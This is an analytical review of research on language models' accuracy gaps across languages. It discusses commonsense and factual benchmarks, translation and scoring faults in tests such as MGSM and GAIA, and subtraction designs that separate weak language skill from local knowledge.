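In Ekpeye and Idoma, the best model does little better than chance on questions that such models mostly answer correctly in other languages. The failure affects questions about nearly all objects, so the rarity of particular objects can't explain it. The models evidently can't read these languages well, which is a language effect. Corrections to the machine translations support this. Native speakers changed an average of 274 characters per question in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, compared with 25 across all languages.

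Lingala and Plateau Malagasy have the opposite pattern, which *Global PIQA* attributes to weaker cultural knowledge. That is plausible because the models clearly understand both languages, but the native items may also be harder in some languages than in others. In Isoko, the best score is 96% on native items and only 60% on neutral ones, and models are unlikely to know more about Isoko customs than about everyday objects. A score of 72% on 100 questions also has a margin of error of about nine points.

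### Italian, Basque and Korean

A closer comparison would keep the question and the place the same and change only the language. *Culturally Grounded Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Italian and English* (De Santis and Alazraki, 2025) provides 120 items that could be used for this. Native speakers wrote them about Italian homes, cooking and entertainment, with topics such as *frittelle di Carnevale* (carnival fritters) and the country sport of *ruzzola*. Each item has two completions that differ by only a word or two. The English translations keep the Italian setting, so the right answer doesn't change. If a model chose correctly in Italian but not in English, a difference in customs would not be the reason.

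De Santis and Alazraki report no model results. The English version of the set also keeps some words in Italian, such as *ruzzola*. These words could help models recover answers, as names in the source language did in the ECLeKTic experiments by Piratla and colleagues.

In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) test models on 356 short Italian stories, which they translated into Standard Basque and then converted into Western Basque, a dialect. In one story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. In the possible version the water gets hot, and in an impossible version it gets cold. The model has to decide whether the story is possible, find the sentences that conflict, and name the physical property involved (here, temperature). It gets credit for a step only if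 it also got the earlier ones right.

| Model | Task | Italian | Standard Basque | Western Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge the story | 87.6% | 84.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Find the conflict | 65.3% | 47.7% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Name the property | 36.4% | 26.8% | 17.6% |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Judge the story | 86.0% | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Find the conflict | 60.3% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
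| Latxa 3.1 70B | Name the property | 40.2% | 30.5% | 28.0% |

The scores in the top row overstate the models' ability. Two thirds of the stories are impossible, so a model that always answered "impossible" would score 67%. Llama's 74.2% in Western Basque is only seven points above that.

Llama lost between 9 and 12 points when the stories changed from Standard to Western Basque, while Latxa, a model trained specifically on Basque, lost between 1 and 3. Both versions described the same objects and events, but the words and their endings changed, as when *galtzak* (trousers) became *prakak*. Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that training in the target language helps a model handle its dialects. This fits the idea that a model needs training on the particular forms of a word, and not just on text about the thing it stands for.

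The comparison favours Latxa, though, because a smaller or larger version of Latxa produced the Western Basque text, and Latxa may cope better than other models with text in its own style. A linguist who inspected the text found a few invented words, such as *totame* for *tomate* (tomato), and some grammatical errors. Stories written by speakers of the dialect would show whether Latxa's advantage is real.

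Some of the failures don't depend on the language. When the conflict was about whether something was edible, Latxa 70B completed all the steps for one of 22 cases in Italian, none in Standard Basque and one in Western Basque. A test in Basque alone might have suggested that Basque text contains too little information about food.

Korean provides a rough check on whether local things are especially hard. Choi, Kim and Son (2025), in *Ko-PIQA*, selected 441 practical questions, starting from three million on a Korean question-and-answer site. Of these, 87 involve things particular to Korea, such as kimchi refrigerators or the care of traditional clothing. The abstract of the paper describes models as struggling with these cultural questions, but the published scores point the other way. Six of the seven models did better on them than on the whole set. By subtraction, the scores on the other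 354 questions are as follows:

| Model | 87 cultural questions | 354 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (Korean) | 87.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| KANANA 1.5 8B (Korean) | 79.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.8% | 57.9% |

Kimchi is presumably common in Korean text, so the frequency explanation predicts good results on questions about it. But Choi and colleagues selected the cultural questions separately, and these may just be easier. GPT-4o wrote the incorrect answer options, and its options may be less convincing for kimchi than for household repairs. Asking the same questions in English would show whether the models know these things only in Korean.

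### How much does rarity matter?

The evidence that frequency matters is much weaker for everyday properties than for named facts. For named facts, researchers have counted mentions, and accuracy changed accordingly when they deleted mentions from one language's training text or added new ones. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports that answers differ between languages more often when the information is rarer. None of the everyday-knowledge studies described here compares a model's errors about an animal, food or tool with how often each language's training text mentions it, or changes that frequency.

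Part of the reason is that mentions of commonsense facts are even harder to count than mentions of facts about named entities. A search for "bathtub" and "large" would miss nearly all the text from which a model could learn how big a bathtub is. Names for kinds of things are also more often ambiguous, like "mandarin fish", and may have no exact equivalent in the other language. Finally, most commonsense tests use familiar objects, so they include few rare ones for comparison.

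Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, collected most of the data needed for such a comparison. They put 3,300 quiz questions to 30 open models in six European languages. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French and between 45% and 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. They also counted the topics' keywords in the training text of one model, OLMo 3, and found that 21% of the topics had fewer than 100,000 mentions. They used these counts to describe the questions but didn't compare them with accuracy.

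Two of Mosolova and Seddah's examples suggest that counting mentions of an entity might not have predicted the models' accuracy well. Only 4 of the 30 models correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. All 30 chose the right diameter for a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, though Katniss is surely more famous than Auroville. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedic sources cover details of popular culture, like the pin, less systematically.

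More direct evidence comes from English. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) takes true-or-false questions that require common sense about well-known entities and replaces those entities with obscure ones. For example, "Could someone in Tokyo take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art?" becomes a question about whether someone in Victor Povzner's hometown could take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery. Povzner was born in Vaughan, Canada, and the gallery is in Thailand. Both questions require the common sense that taxis don't cross oceans.

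The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 67% on the questions and from 93% to 71% on a similar set of claims. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the claims fell from 84% to 42%, partly because it declined to answer more of them. On the claims it did answer, its accuracy fell from about 87% to 59%.

Most of this probably reflects missing facts about the entities. Toroghi and colleagues checked the individual statements in o1's answers, and the share that were true fell from 95% to 69%. But the share of o1's answers in which every step followed from the ones before it also fell, from 100% to 83%. For the older GPT-3.5, that share hardly changed (90% and 89%). Unfamiliar entities may therefore disrupt a model's reasoning as well as its recall.

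When the researchers substituted rarer entities, they also deliberately added reasoning steps to some questions. The original Tokyo question names the city, while the new one requires the model to work out Povzner's hometown first. They also measured rarity by the number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, rather than by mentions in training text. The questions are all in English and about named entities, so they don't show whether a model misjudges a rare animal in one language but not in another.

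Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested ordinary nouns in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*. They gave nine models a false definition of a Mandarin word, then asked them to translate a sentence containing it into English. For example, they defined 码农 (programmer) as "apple". If models know the usual meanings of rare words less well, they should accept false definitions of those words more readily.

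The experiment used 150 names of animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, divided into three groups by their frequency in a large Chinese corpus. The table shows how often the models adopted the new meaning:

| Frequency of the Mandarin word | New meaning from another category | New meaning from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71% | 76% |
| Medium | 75% | 79% |
| Low | 79% | 83% |

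Both meanings made sense in the sentence when they came from the same category, such as two fruits, so the models weren't just correcting an absurd sentence. The frequency of the redefined word mattered, but the frequency of the usual Mandarin word for the new meaning made no significant difference. The effect remained when Wu and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had translated the word correctly without the false definition, so it isn't due only to words that the models couldn't translate.

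The differences between the groups are small compared with those between models. When both meanings came from the same category, the smallest DeepSeek model adopted the new one 28% of the time, while the larger Gemma model almost always did. The evidence is also indirect, because the models translated words rather than judging properties. A model could keep translating a word as "tapir" after being given a new meaning and still be unable to say how big a tapir is.

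## How much of a gap does the benchmark create?

A language gap can come from the test as well as from the model. MGSM, a widely used mathematics benchmark, is a useful case because it requires no knowledge of rare entities. It consists of 250 English grade-school problems, professionally translated into ten other languages, and every answer is a whole number. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on it in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. The amount of training text can't explain why the French score was lower than the Swahili one, since there is far more text in French.

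### Misread numbers and mistranslated problems

More than half of the French gap came from the program that reads the answers. It was written for English number formats, so when GPT-5 wrote two thousand the French way, as 2.000, the program read it as 2. It also failed to convert Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B, which often uses them, scored 45.2% in Bengali with the original program and 86.4% with a better one.

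The questions contained errors too. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. To find such errors, Peter and colleagues selected the questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked that models could now solve them. They also reworded 22 of the English questions, including one that asked how long it takes to peel some potatoes without specifying minutes or seconds.

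The table shows the difference between each model's English score and its average in the other ten languages, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Original test | Better reading of answers | Corrected questions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 points | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

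Correcting the benchmark nearly removed the gap for the strongest models and reduced it for the others. GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. GPT-OSS 20B's gap between English and Swahili fell only from 22.0 points to 18.4, so most of that gap is real.

But the method partly guarantees the result for the strong models, because their failures determined which questions the researchers rewrote, and the rewriting continued until models could solve them. This process could have simplified translations that were correct but hard to understand. Reading the models' answers more accurately doesn't have this problem, but it accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Bilingual readers could establish how many translations were really wrong by checking all 250 without seeing any model's answers. They would also catch errors that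 don't prevent models from solving a problem. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", and most models still solved it.

Peter and colleagues warn that MGSM is now saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly every problem in every language, and that harder tests might still reveal large gaps. Bajpai and colleagues found that ECLeKTic still reveals large gaps.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports 525 translation defects in MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages, and faulty answer-checking programs in another, IndicIFEval. Answer keys can also be mistranslated. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) describe a question that asks for a three-letter country code. The answer is CUB, for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub, so a correct answer would have been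 marked wrong.

### The cost of a translation error

To estimate what such errors cost on average, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, used machine translations of three English tests into the official languages of the EU. The tests cover academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC) and mathematics (GSM8K, from which MGSM also comes). Four language models marked the errors in the translations. The team then fitted this formula to the results of eight other models on 651 translated questions:

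probability of a correct answer = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the model answers the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

S is included because a translator can faithfully copy a mistake from the original. One English science question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. A true translation error changes the question, as when the option "Wrong" in an item about moral judgements became "Faux" in French, which means factually false.

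A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that a model answered correctly in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Faults in the English originals cost about 3.5 points, though this estimate is uncertain, and leaving them out of the formula hardly changed the cost of translation errors. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers, so the overall loss on its markings is

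0.63 × 6.8 ≈ 4.3 points

Correcting the MGSM questions narrowed GPT-5's gap by a similar amount, 3.5 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the languages, translators and methods all differ.

The estimate is a correlation. Long, complicated questions give a translator more chances to make a mistake, and they may also be harder for a model in a second language even when translated perfectly. The error marks are unreliable too. GPT-5.2 agreed with professional linguists better than the other automatic annotators did, but it scored only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If GPT-5.2's mistakes are random, the true effect of a translation error is larger than the estimate.

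Thellmann and colleagues also report that removing the effect of errors would leave the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but their formula gives an error the same effect on every model, so the ranking could hardly have changed. The faults in MGSM affected models very differently. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B was 29 points behind a smaller Gemma 3 model before the corrections and 6 points ahead afterwards, mainly because of the numerals.

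### Names in a form nobody uses

A question about an entity may contain no clue except the name, whereas the names in a school mathematics problem don't matter. Translators often have no standard form of a name to follow. Reviewers for *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), which re-examines a machine-translation benchmark, found the London place name Aldwych written in Japanese as "arudowikku", when the usual form is closer to "ōrudowitchi". A translator into South Azerbaijani had translated the name of the racing car Black Beauty with the local words for "black" and "beautiful", but the reviewer preferred to keep the English sound. The Chinese version of the festival name "Rock Basement" in ECLeKTic had a similar fault.

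None of these examples comes with a measured average effect. Gopal and colleagues provide a rough one from their test of whether two names belong to the same person. They asked Qwen2.5-7B in English about names in three forms, and averaged its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, so that guessing would give 50%:

| Form of the names | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Devanagari script | 66.7% |
| Usual Latin spelling | 78.1% |
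| Latin spelling produced by a program | 55–58% |

The programs turned George Eliot into "jorja iliyata" and Indira Gandhi into "imdira gamdhi". The model scored at least 20 points lower with these spellings than with the usual ones, and it did better with the original Devanagari. A human translator would rarely produce such odd spellings, so the loss in a real benchmark is probably smaller. The task also involves matching names rather than recalling facts.

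Nishida and colleagues found that small spelling changes in their English questions made little difference. Those spellings came from Wikipedia redirects, which take readers from a variant of a name to the right article, so people presumably use most of them. But a spelling that a translator invents may not appear anywhere in the training corpus, even if the corpus mentions the entity often.

### Ungrammatical templates

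Many tests of factual knowledge are built from templates. A program inserts names into a sentence such as "[X] was born in [Y]", which has been translated once into each language. Kassner and colleagues built their test this way, and Qi and colleagues drew on it for theirs. In heavily inflected languages, the resulting sentences are often ungrammatical. For example, the Russian template for "was born" uses the masculine form even when the subject is a woman, such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

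Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared these templates with translations of the complete sentences. Llama-2-7B had to rank the right answer above 50 others of the same type. The other answers were chosen at random, so they were easier to reject than the hard distractors in the Persian experiment.

| Language | Template | Whole sentence, Google Translate | Whole sentence, ChatGPT |
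|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |

Replacing the templates with sentences from Google Translate raised accuracy in seven of the nine languages, by up to 24 points. Some templates had the wrong meaning. The Czech template for capitals used *kapitál*, which means financial capital. With the correct term, *hlavní město*, the model's accuracy in naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%. A researcher who relied on the template might have concluded that the model knew fewer capitals in Czech than it did.

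Better grammar explains only part of the improvement. Google Translate sometimes added information, such as that *The Pianist* is a film. In Chinese it often kept a name in Latin letters or put the Latin spelling in brackets, much as Liu and colleagues did when they added English names to their questions. ChatGPT had instructions to use fixed translations of the names and consistent wording. Its gains were much smaller, at most 3.6 points, and in Croatian it did worse than the template. The ChatGPT figures are probably the better guide to the effect of grammar alone, although its translations may have had other weaknesses.

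The original test also accepts only the dictionary form of an answer, even when the sentence requires an inflected one. In a Slavic language, for example, "Stockholm" needs a different ending after "was born in". For relations of this kind, the model ranked the inflected form of the right answer about six to nine places above the dictionary form. Semenov and Sennrich counted both forms as correct.

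Kassner and colleagues earlier saw little effect when they corrected the templates by hand in German, Hindi and Japanese. They used multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and their study has no language in common with Semenov and Sennrich's, so either difference could explain the disagreement. Semenov and Sennrich did not test English or compare languages, because each language has a different set of facts. Their results show that templates can make a model's factual recall look worse than it is, but do not show how much of the gap with English the templates cause.

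### Questions from another country

A translation can be accurate but unsuitable for its readers. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, who work for the translation company LILT, looked for such problems in GAIA, a set of tasks in which a model has to search the web, read files or calculate. One machine-translated task asked Korean users about returning bottles for money on a road trip along American highways, with distances in miles. The reviewers changed the task to use Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme.

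They revised 165 tasks in each of five languages, correcting translation errors and answer keys together. Averaged over the languages, the gap with English fell from 28 to 8 points for GPT-5.4, from 33 to 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 41 to 19 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest remaining gap was 30 points, for Claude in Arabic.

It is unclear how much of this came from the foreign setting. For about half of the tasks that reviewers had marked as culturally unsuitable, the revision changed whether Gemini's answer was right. The figure was 68% for tasks where the question and the answer key didn't match, and 41% for those with clumsy wording. But many tasks had several faults, and a model searching the web can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the unrevised tasks twice would show how many answers change by chance.

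Adapting a question to the country also means it is no longer a parallel item. Kim and colleagues had reviewers check that the difficulty stayed about the same, which may be good enough for a task about recycling but wouldn't work for a question about an entity. Replacing Canada with South Korea in the question about Ottawa would change the fact and its frequency along with the language. Naming the country in the question, as Yin and colleagues did, avoids this.

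### Can a translated test stand in for a native one?

Even a faultless translation of an English test asks mostly about things that English speakers chose to ask about. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, examined whether such a test still ranks models correctly. They gave 29 models a machine-translated MMLU and tests with native items in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

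τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

They then tried to predict each model's native score from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, and checked whether adding its translated MMLU score improved the prediction. A strong model does well on almost any test, so we would learn little about the tests from agreement between rankings alone.

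| Native test | Kendall's τ | Does the translated score improve the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | Yes |
| Lithuanian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | Weak evidence |
| Estonian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | Weak evidence |
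| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | No clear evidence |

The translated test was a good substitute where the native test covers similar school subjects. It was the worst substitute for the test on Swedish people and events, which is the closest of the seven to the entity questions in most studies of language-dependent errors. That test is also the only one in which models have to write the answer instead of choosing it. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would show whether the format or the subject is responsible for the poor match.

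The results for Chinese are less favourable. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) tested six models on a sample of OpenAI's Chinese translation of MMLU and on native Chinese exam questions from INCLUDE. GPT-4o scored 78% on both. DeepSeek's chat model and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored below it on the translated questions (77% and 73%) but above it on the native ones (both 85%). Across all six models, the published scores give a τ of only 0.33.

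The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from the Nordic and Baltic results. The 29 models tested there ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and a very small model will score below a very large one on almost any test. The six in the Chinese study were closer in ability, and three came from Chinese developers. Those three may have learned more about Chinese exam subjects, or they may handle natural Chinese better. Lin and colleagues can't separate these explanations because the two tests contain different questions.

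### Can English wording help a model?

Translation could also make a model look better than it is, if English phrasing survives in the translated question and a model trained mostly on English picks up on it. Lin and colleagues divide the effect of translation into two parts:

translated score − score on the same questions in natural Chinese = gain from English cues − loss from mistranslation

Several ways of measuring the gain gave conflicting results. In one experiment, three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points higher on the original English questions than on the Chinese questions translated back into English (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Missing cues could explain the loss, but so could errors in the back-translation. Without one model whose answers the scoring program often couldn't read, the difference was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant.

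In another experiment, a language model rewrote the translated questions in more natural Chinese while keeping their content. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, though the interval (−1.7 to 7.1) includes zero. They should have fallen if English cues had been helping. Lin and colleagues emphasize that scores rose by 10.3 points on questions with a lot of English "residue" and fell by 1.5 points on those with little.

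But they had sorted the questions by results rather than by wording. A question counted as high in residue if the three OpenAI models all got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese, and as low if all three got it right in both languages. Those models had room to improve only on the high-residue questions, so random changes in their answers would produce the same pattern. Having bilingual readers rate the wording before anyone tests a model would avoid this.

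These small, mixed results don't contradict the loss of about 4 points from translation errors in European languages. That estimate compares faulty translations with sound ones, whereas Lin and colleagues looked for an effect in the opposite direction. Their audit also found that in 2 of the 228 sampled questions, the Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions.

### What the remaining errors are about

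Even when a benchmark's questions and scoring are sound, a wrong answer may have little to do with language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted by hand all the errors that one large Qwen model made in 11 languages and found that few came from misunderstanding the question. On a translated mathematics competition, most were reasoning errors, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors, including over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese.

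The "factual" category is broad, though, because a model that doesn't recognize a person's name in Bengali will give a wrong fact, and the error will look like missing knowledge. The models in this study nearly always reasoned in English, so they had to convert the name into English first and could garble it, as happened with "Preconsa". Asking the same questions in English, as INCLUDE-2.0 does with local exam questions, would help identify such cases.

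Skorobogat and colleagues also compared six models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users rate chatbots' answers. The correlations were slightly negative, at −0.09 for the mathematics competition and −0.26 for INCLUDE. Translated and native tests agreed strongly in Swedish and Lithuanian, but those comparisons were between one exam and another, while LMArena users may care more about how well an answer reads. The LMArena correlations are also unreliable because they are based on only six models, which form three pairs of similar strength.

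As an alternative, they had models translate English passages through four languages in turn and back into English, and counted how many came back without serious errors. The Qwen model succeeded 80% of the time with widely used languages, but 1.2% of the time on two chains that included languages such as Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, fell from 97% to 59%. One weak language can ruin a whole chain, so the scores don't show which language caused a failure. Still, they suggest that the share of comprehension errors would be higher in Quechua than in French or Chinese, and that correcting the benchmark would probably leave most of the gap for Quechua in place.

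## How can weak language skill be told from missing knowledge?

Even on a faultless test, a low score in Quechua could mean that a model reads Quechua badly or that it lacks the facts. Asking the same questions in English helps to separate the two. If the model then answers correctly, it has the facts, and its weak Quechua caused the errors. But a model may have learned facts about a Quechua-speaking region mainly from Quechua text, and English could make them harder to recall. The gap between the two scores reflects both this effect and weak Quechua skill, which can cancel each other out.

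A crossed design separates them by using two kinds of question. Universal questions, for example about chemistry, have the same answer everywhere. Local questions are about a particular region. Researchers ask both kinds in the local language and in English. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Local language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal questions | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
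| Local questions | 50% | 55% | −5 points |

Universal questions need no local knowledge, so the difference of −20 points estimates the language effect. The local questions lose only 5 points, so the local language seems to help with local facts:

local-language advantage = difference on local questions − difference on universal questions = −5 − (−20) = 15 points

Someone who looked only at the local questions would conclude that English gives better access to local facts. The frequency explanation predicts a positive advantage if people write about local facts mostly in the local language and transfer between languages is incomplete. The subtraction works only if the language effect and any harm from translation are the same size for both kinds of question.

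### Local questions without a universal set

For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions for each of 31 languages. The topics came from the 6,000 most visited pages of each language's Wikipedia, excluding those that annotators rated as known worldwide. Translators then put the questions into English. Three models scored higher in the original language than in English: Gemini 2.0 Flash by 6.1 points, Llama 3.1 405B by 6.4 and GPT-4o by 3.1. The weaker Mixtral 8x22B scored 2.2 points lower in the original language.

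The scoring program couldn't read most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English answers, and this alone made the model appear to do 24.2 points better in the original language. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their conclusions about transfer.

For some languages, scores on English versions of the questions point to weak language skill. The Bengali questions ranked 26th of the 31 sets by average score when models answered in Bengali, but fourth when they answered in English. The models evidently had many of the facts but struggled with Bengali.

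Average accuracy was lower on the half of the questions about less visited pages (21% against 24%), but the original language helped almost as much there (1.56 points against 1.61). Popularity therefore predicted accuracy but not how much the original language helped, at least among these pages, which were all widely read.

*MultiLoKo* also includes English questions translated into the other 30 languages, but these can't serve as the universal set. They cover topics local to English speakers, so English may have its own advantage on them, and the subtraction would add the two advantages together. The same problem affects an earlier crossed design in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It used the same templates to ask about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool, in the United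 States and six other places. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, but about one point lower in Persian on questions about Iran. They also scored higher in English on questions about American life.

*CulturALL* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks set in particular cultures. Accuracy was 36.4% with English translations, 8.1 points lower than with the original prompts. The comparison has no universal questions to measure how much better the models understood English, so the true advantage of the original languages could be larger.

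### Three gaps

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, did the full subtraction with 79 models and 13 languages. Their 2,058 universal questions come from Global-MMLU, a translated version of the English exam benchmark MMLU. The local questions come from regional tests, mostly exams, and range from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and native speakers then removed poor translations and questions that needed no local knowledge.

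The team estimated each model's ability on each kind of question in each language:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A question has the same difficulty in both languages. The universal gap is a model's ability on universal questions in the local language minus its ability on them in English, and the local gap is the same difference for local questions. The local-language advantage is the local gap minus the universal gap. Zhang and colleagues call it the "KnowledgeGap", though it doesn't mean a fact is missing.

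Each gap compares two abilities estimated from the same questions, so the questions' difficulties cancel out. The formula mainly expresses gaps in log-odds instead of percentage points. The average universal gap was −0.79, which would lower a score of 70% in English to 51% in the local language.

The table shows the average gaps, with the languages that have the least digital text at the top:

| Languages | Universal gap | Local gap | Local-language advantage |
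|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The advantage was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. In most languages, the raw scores did not show it because the models were better at English. The language effect shrank as the amount of text grew, but the advantage showed no clear trend.

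Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do worse in local languages largely because of limited language skill, not because they lack cultural knowledge. The subtraction can't show that models have this knowledge, because it only compares two languages. A model could have a large advantage and still get most local questions wrong in both.

Their results for specially adapted models fit the claim about language skill. Five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all had a better local gap than general models in the same language, by 0.52 on average. Their local-language advantage rose by only 0.17 on average, and it fell slightly in Persian and Arabic.

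### The direction of translation

In *The Masked Advantage*, the universal questions were English originals, and the local questions were originals in the local language. Each kind of question therefore had its translated version in a different language. Let L be the language effect, K the true local-language advantage, u the loss from translating a universal question and v the loss from translating a local one. Then

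universal gap = L − u

local gap = L + K + v

local gap − universal gap = K + u + v

The two translation losses, u and v, add together, so imperfect translation would produce a positive result even if K were zero. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that an error in a machine-translated question lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points. If every translated question contained such an error, u and v would together add about 0.5 to 0.6 in log-odds at scores near 50%, which is well over half of the typical advantage. The real losses are probably much smaller, because many translations contain no error, native speakers checked the local questions, and Global-MMLU's translations are fairly good.

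Translation can't easily explain the differences between models, because all of them answered the same questions. In Chinese, models from Chinese developers had an advantage of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the rest. In Arabic, the two models from the United Arab Emirates had an advantage of 1.25, compared with 0.65 for the rest. Local training text could be the reason. Some developers may also have trained on the regional tests, several of which are public, and their models may have memorized the original wording.

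### Native questions of both kinds

*INCLUDE-2.0* offers a better check, because its universal questions are native items too. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams and professional licensing tests. GPT-5.5 translated all of them into English and sorted them into four types:

- Region-agnostic questions are universal, such as those about physics or logic.
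- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on local rules, such as speed limits.
- Region-anchored questions are about a place but have well-documented answers, such as the dates of a major war.
- Region-embedded questions are about things recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or traditional instruments.

Translation now runs in the same direction for both kinds of question, so the universal gap becomes L + u, and the subtraction gives K + v − u. The losses u and v cancel if translation harms both kinds equally.

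GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on region-embedded questions in the original languages and 63.4% in English, a gain of 9.1 points. On region-agnostic questions it scored 78.7% and 76.0%, a gain of 2.7. The local-language advantage is therefore 9.1 − 2.7 = 6.4 points. The same calculation for two other models gives:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the original language, region-agnostic | 2.7 | 1.0 | −10.1 |
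| Gain, region-anchored | 3.6 | 1.1 | −7.6 |
| Gain, region-embedded | 9.1 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Advantage, region-anchored | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Advantage, region-embedded | 6.4 | 5.2 | 9.8 |

Llama 3.1 70B has the largest advantage on region-embedded questions, although it does slightly better on them in English. This is the masking that Zhang and colleagues describe. For the two commercial models, the advantage nearly disappears on well-documented facts, which fits the frequency explanation because English text covers those facts well. Region-conditional questions, which concern rules and laws, fit the explanation less well. The advantage on them is 1.9 points for GPT-5.5 but 7.2 for Claude, more than Claude's advantage on region-embedded questions.

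The advantage survives when both kinds of question are native, so opposite directions of translation can't fully explain it. But translation may still harm local questions more, because the name of a folk dance or a dish is harder to translate into English than a physics problem, and nobody checked all the English versions.

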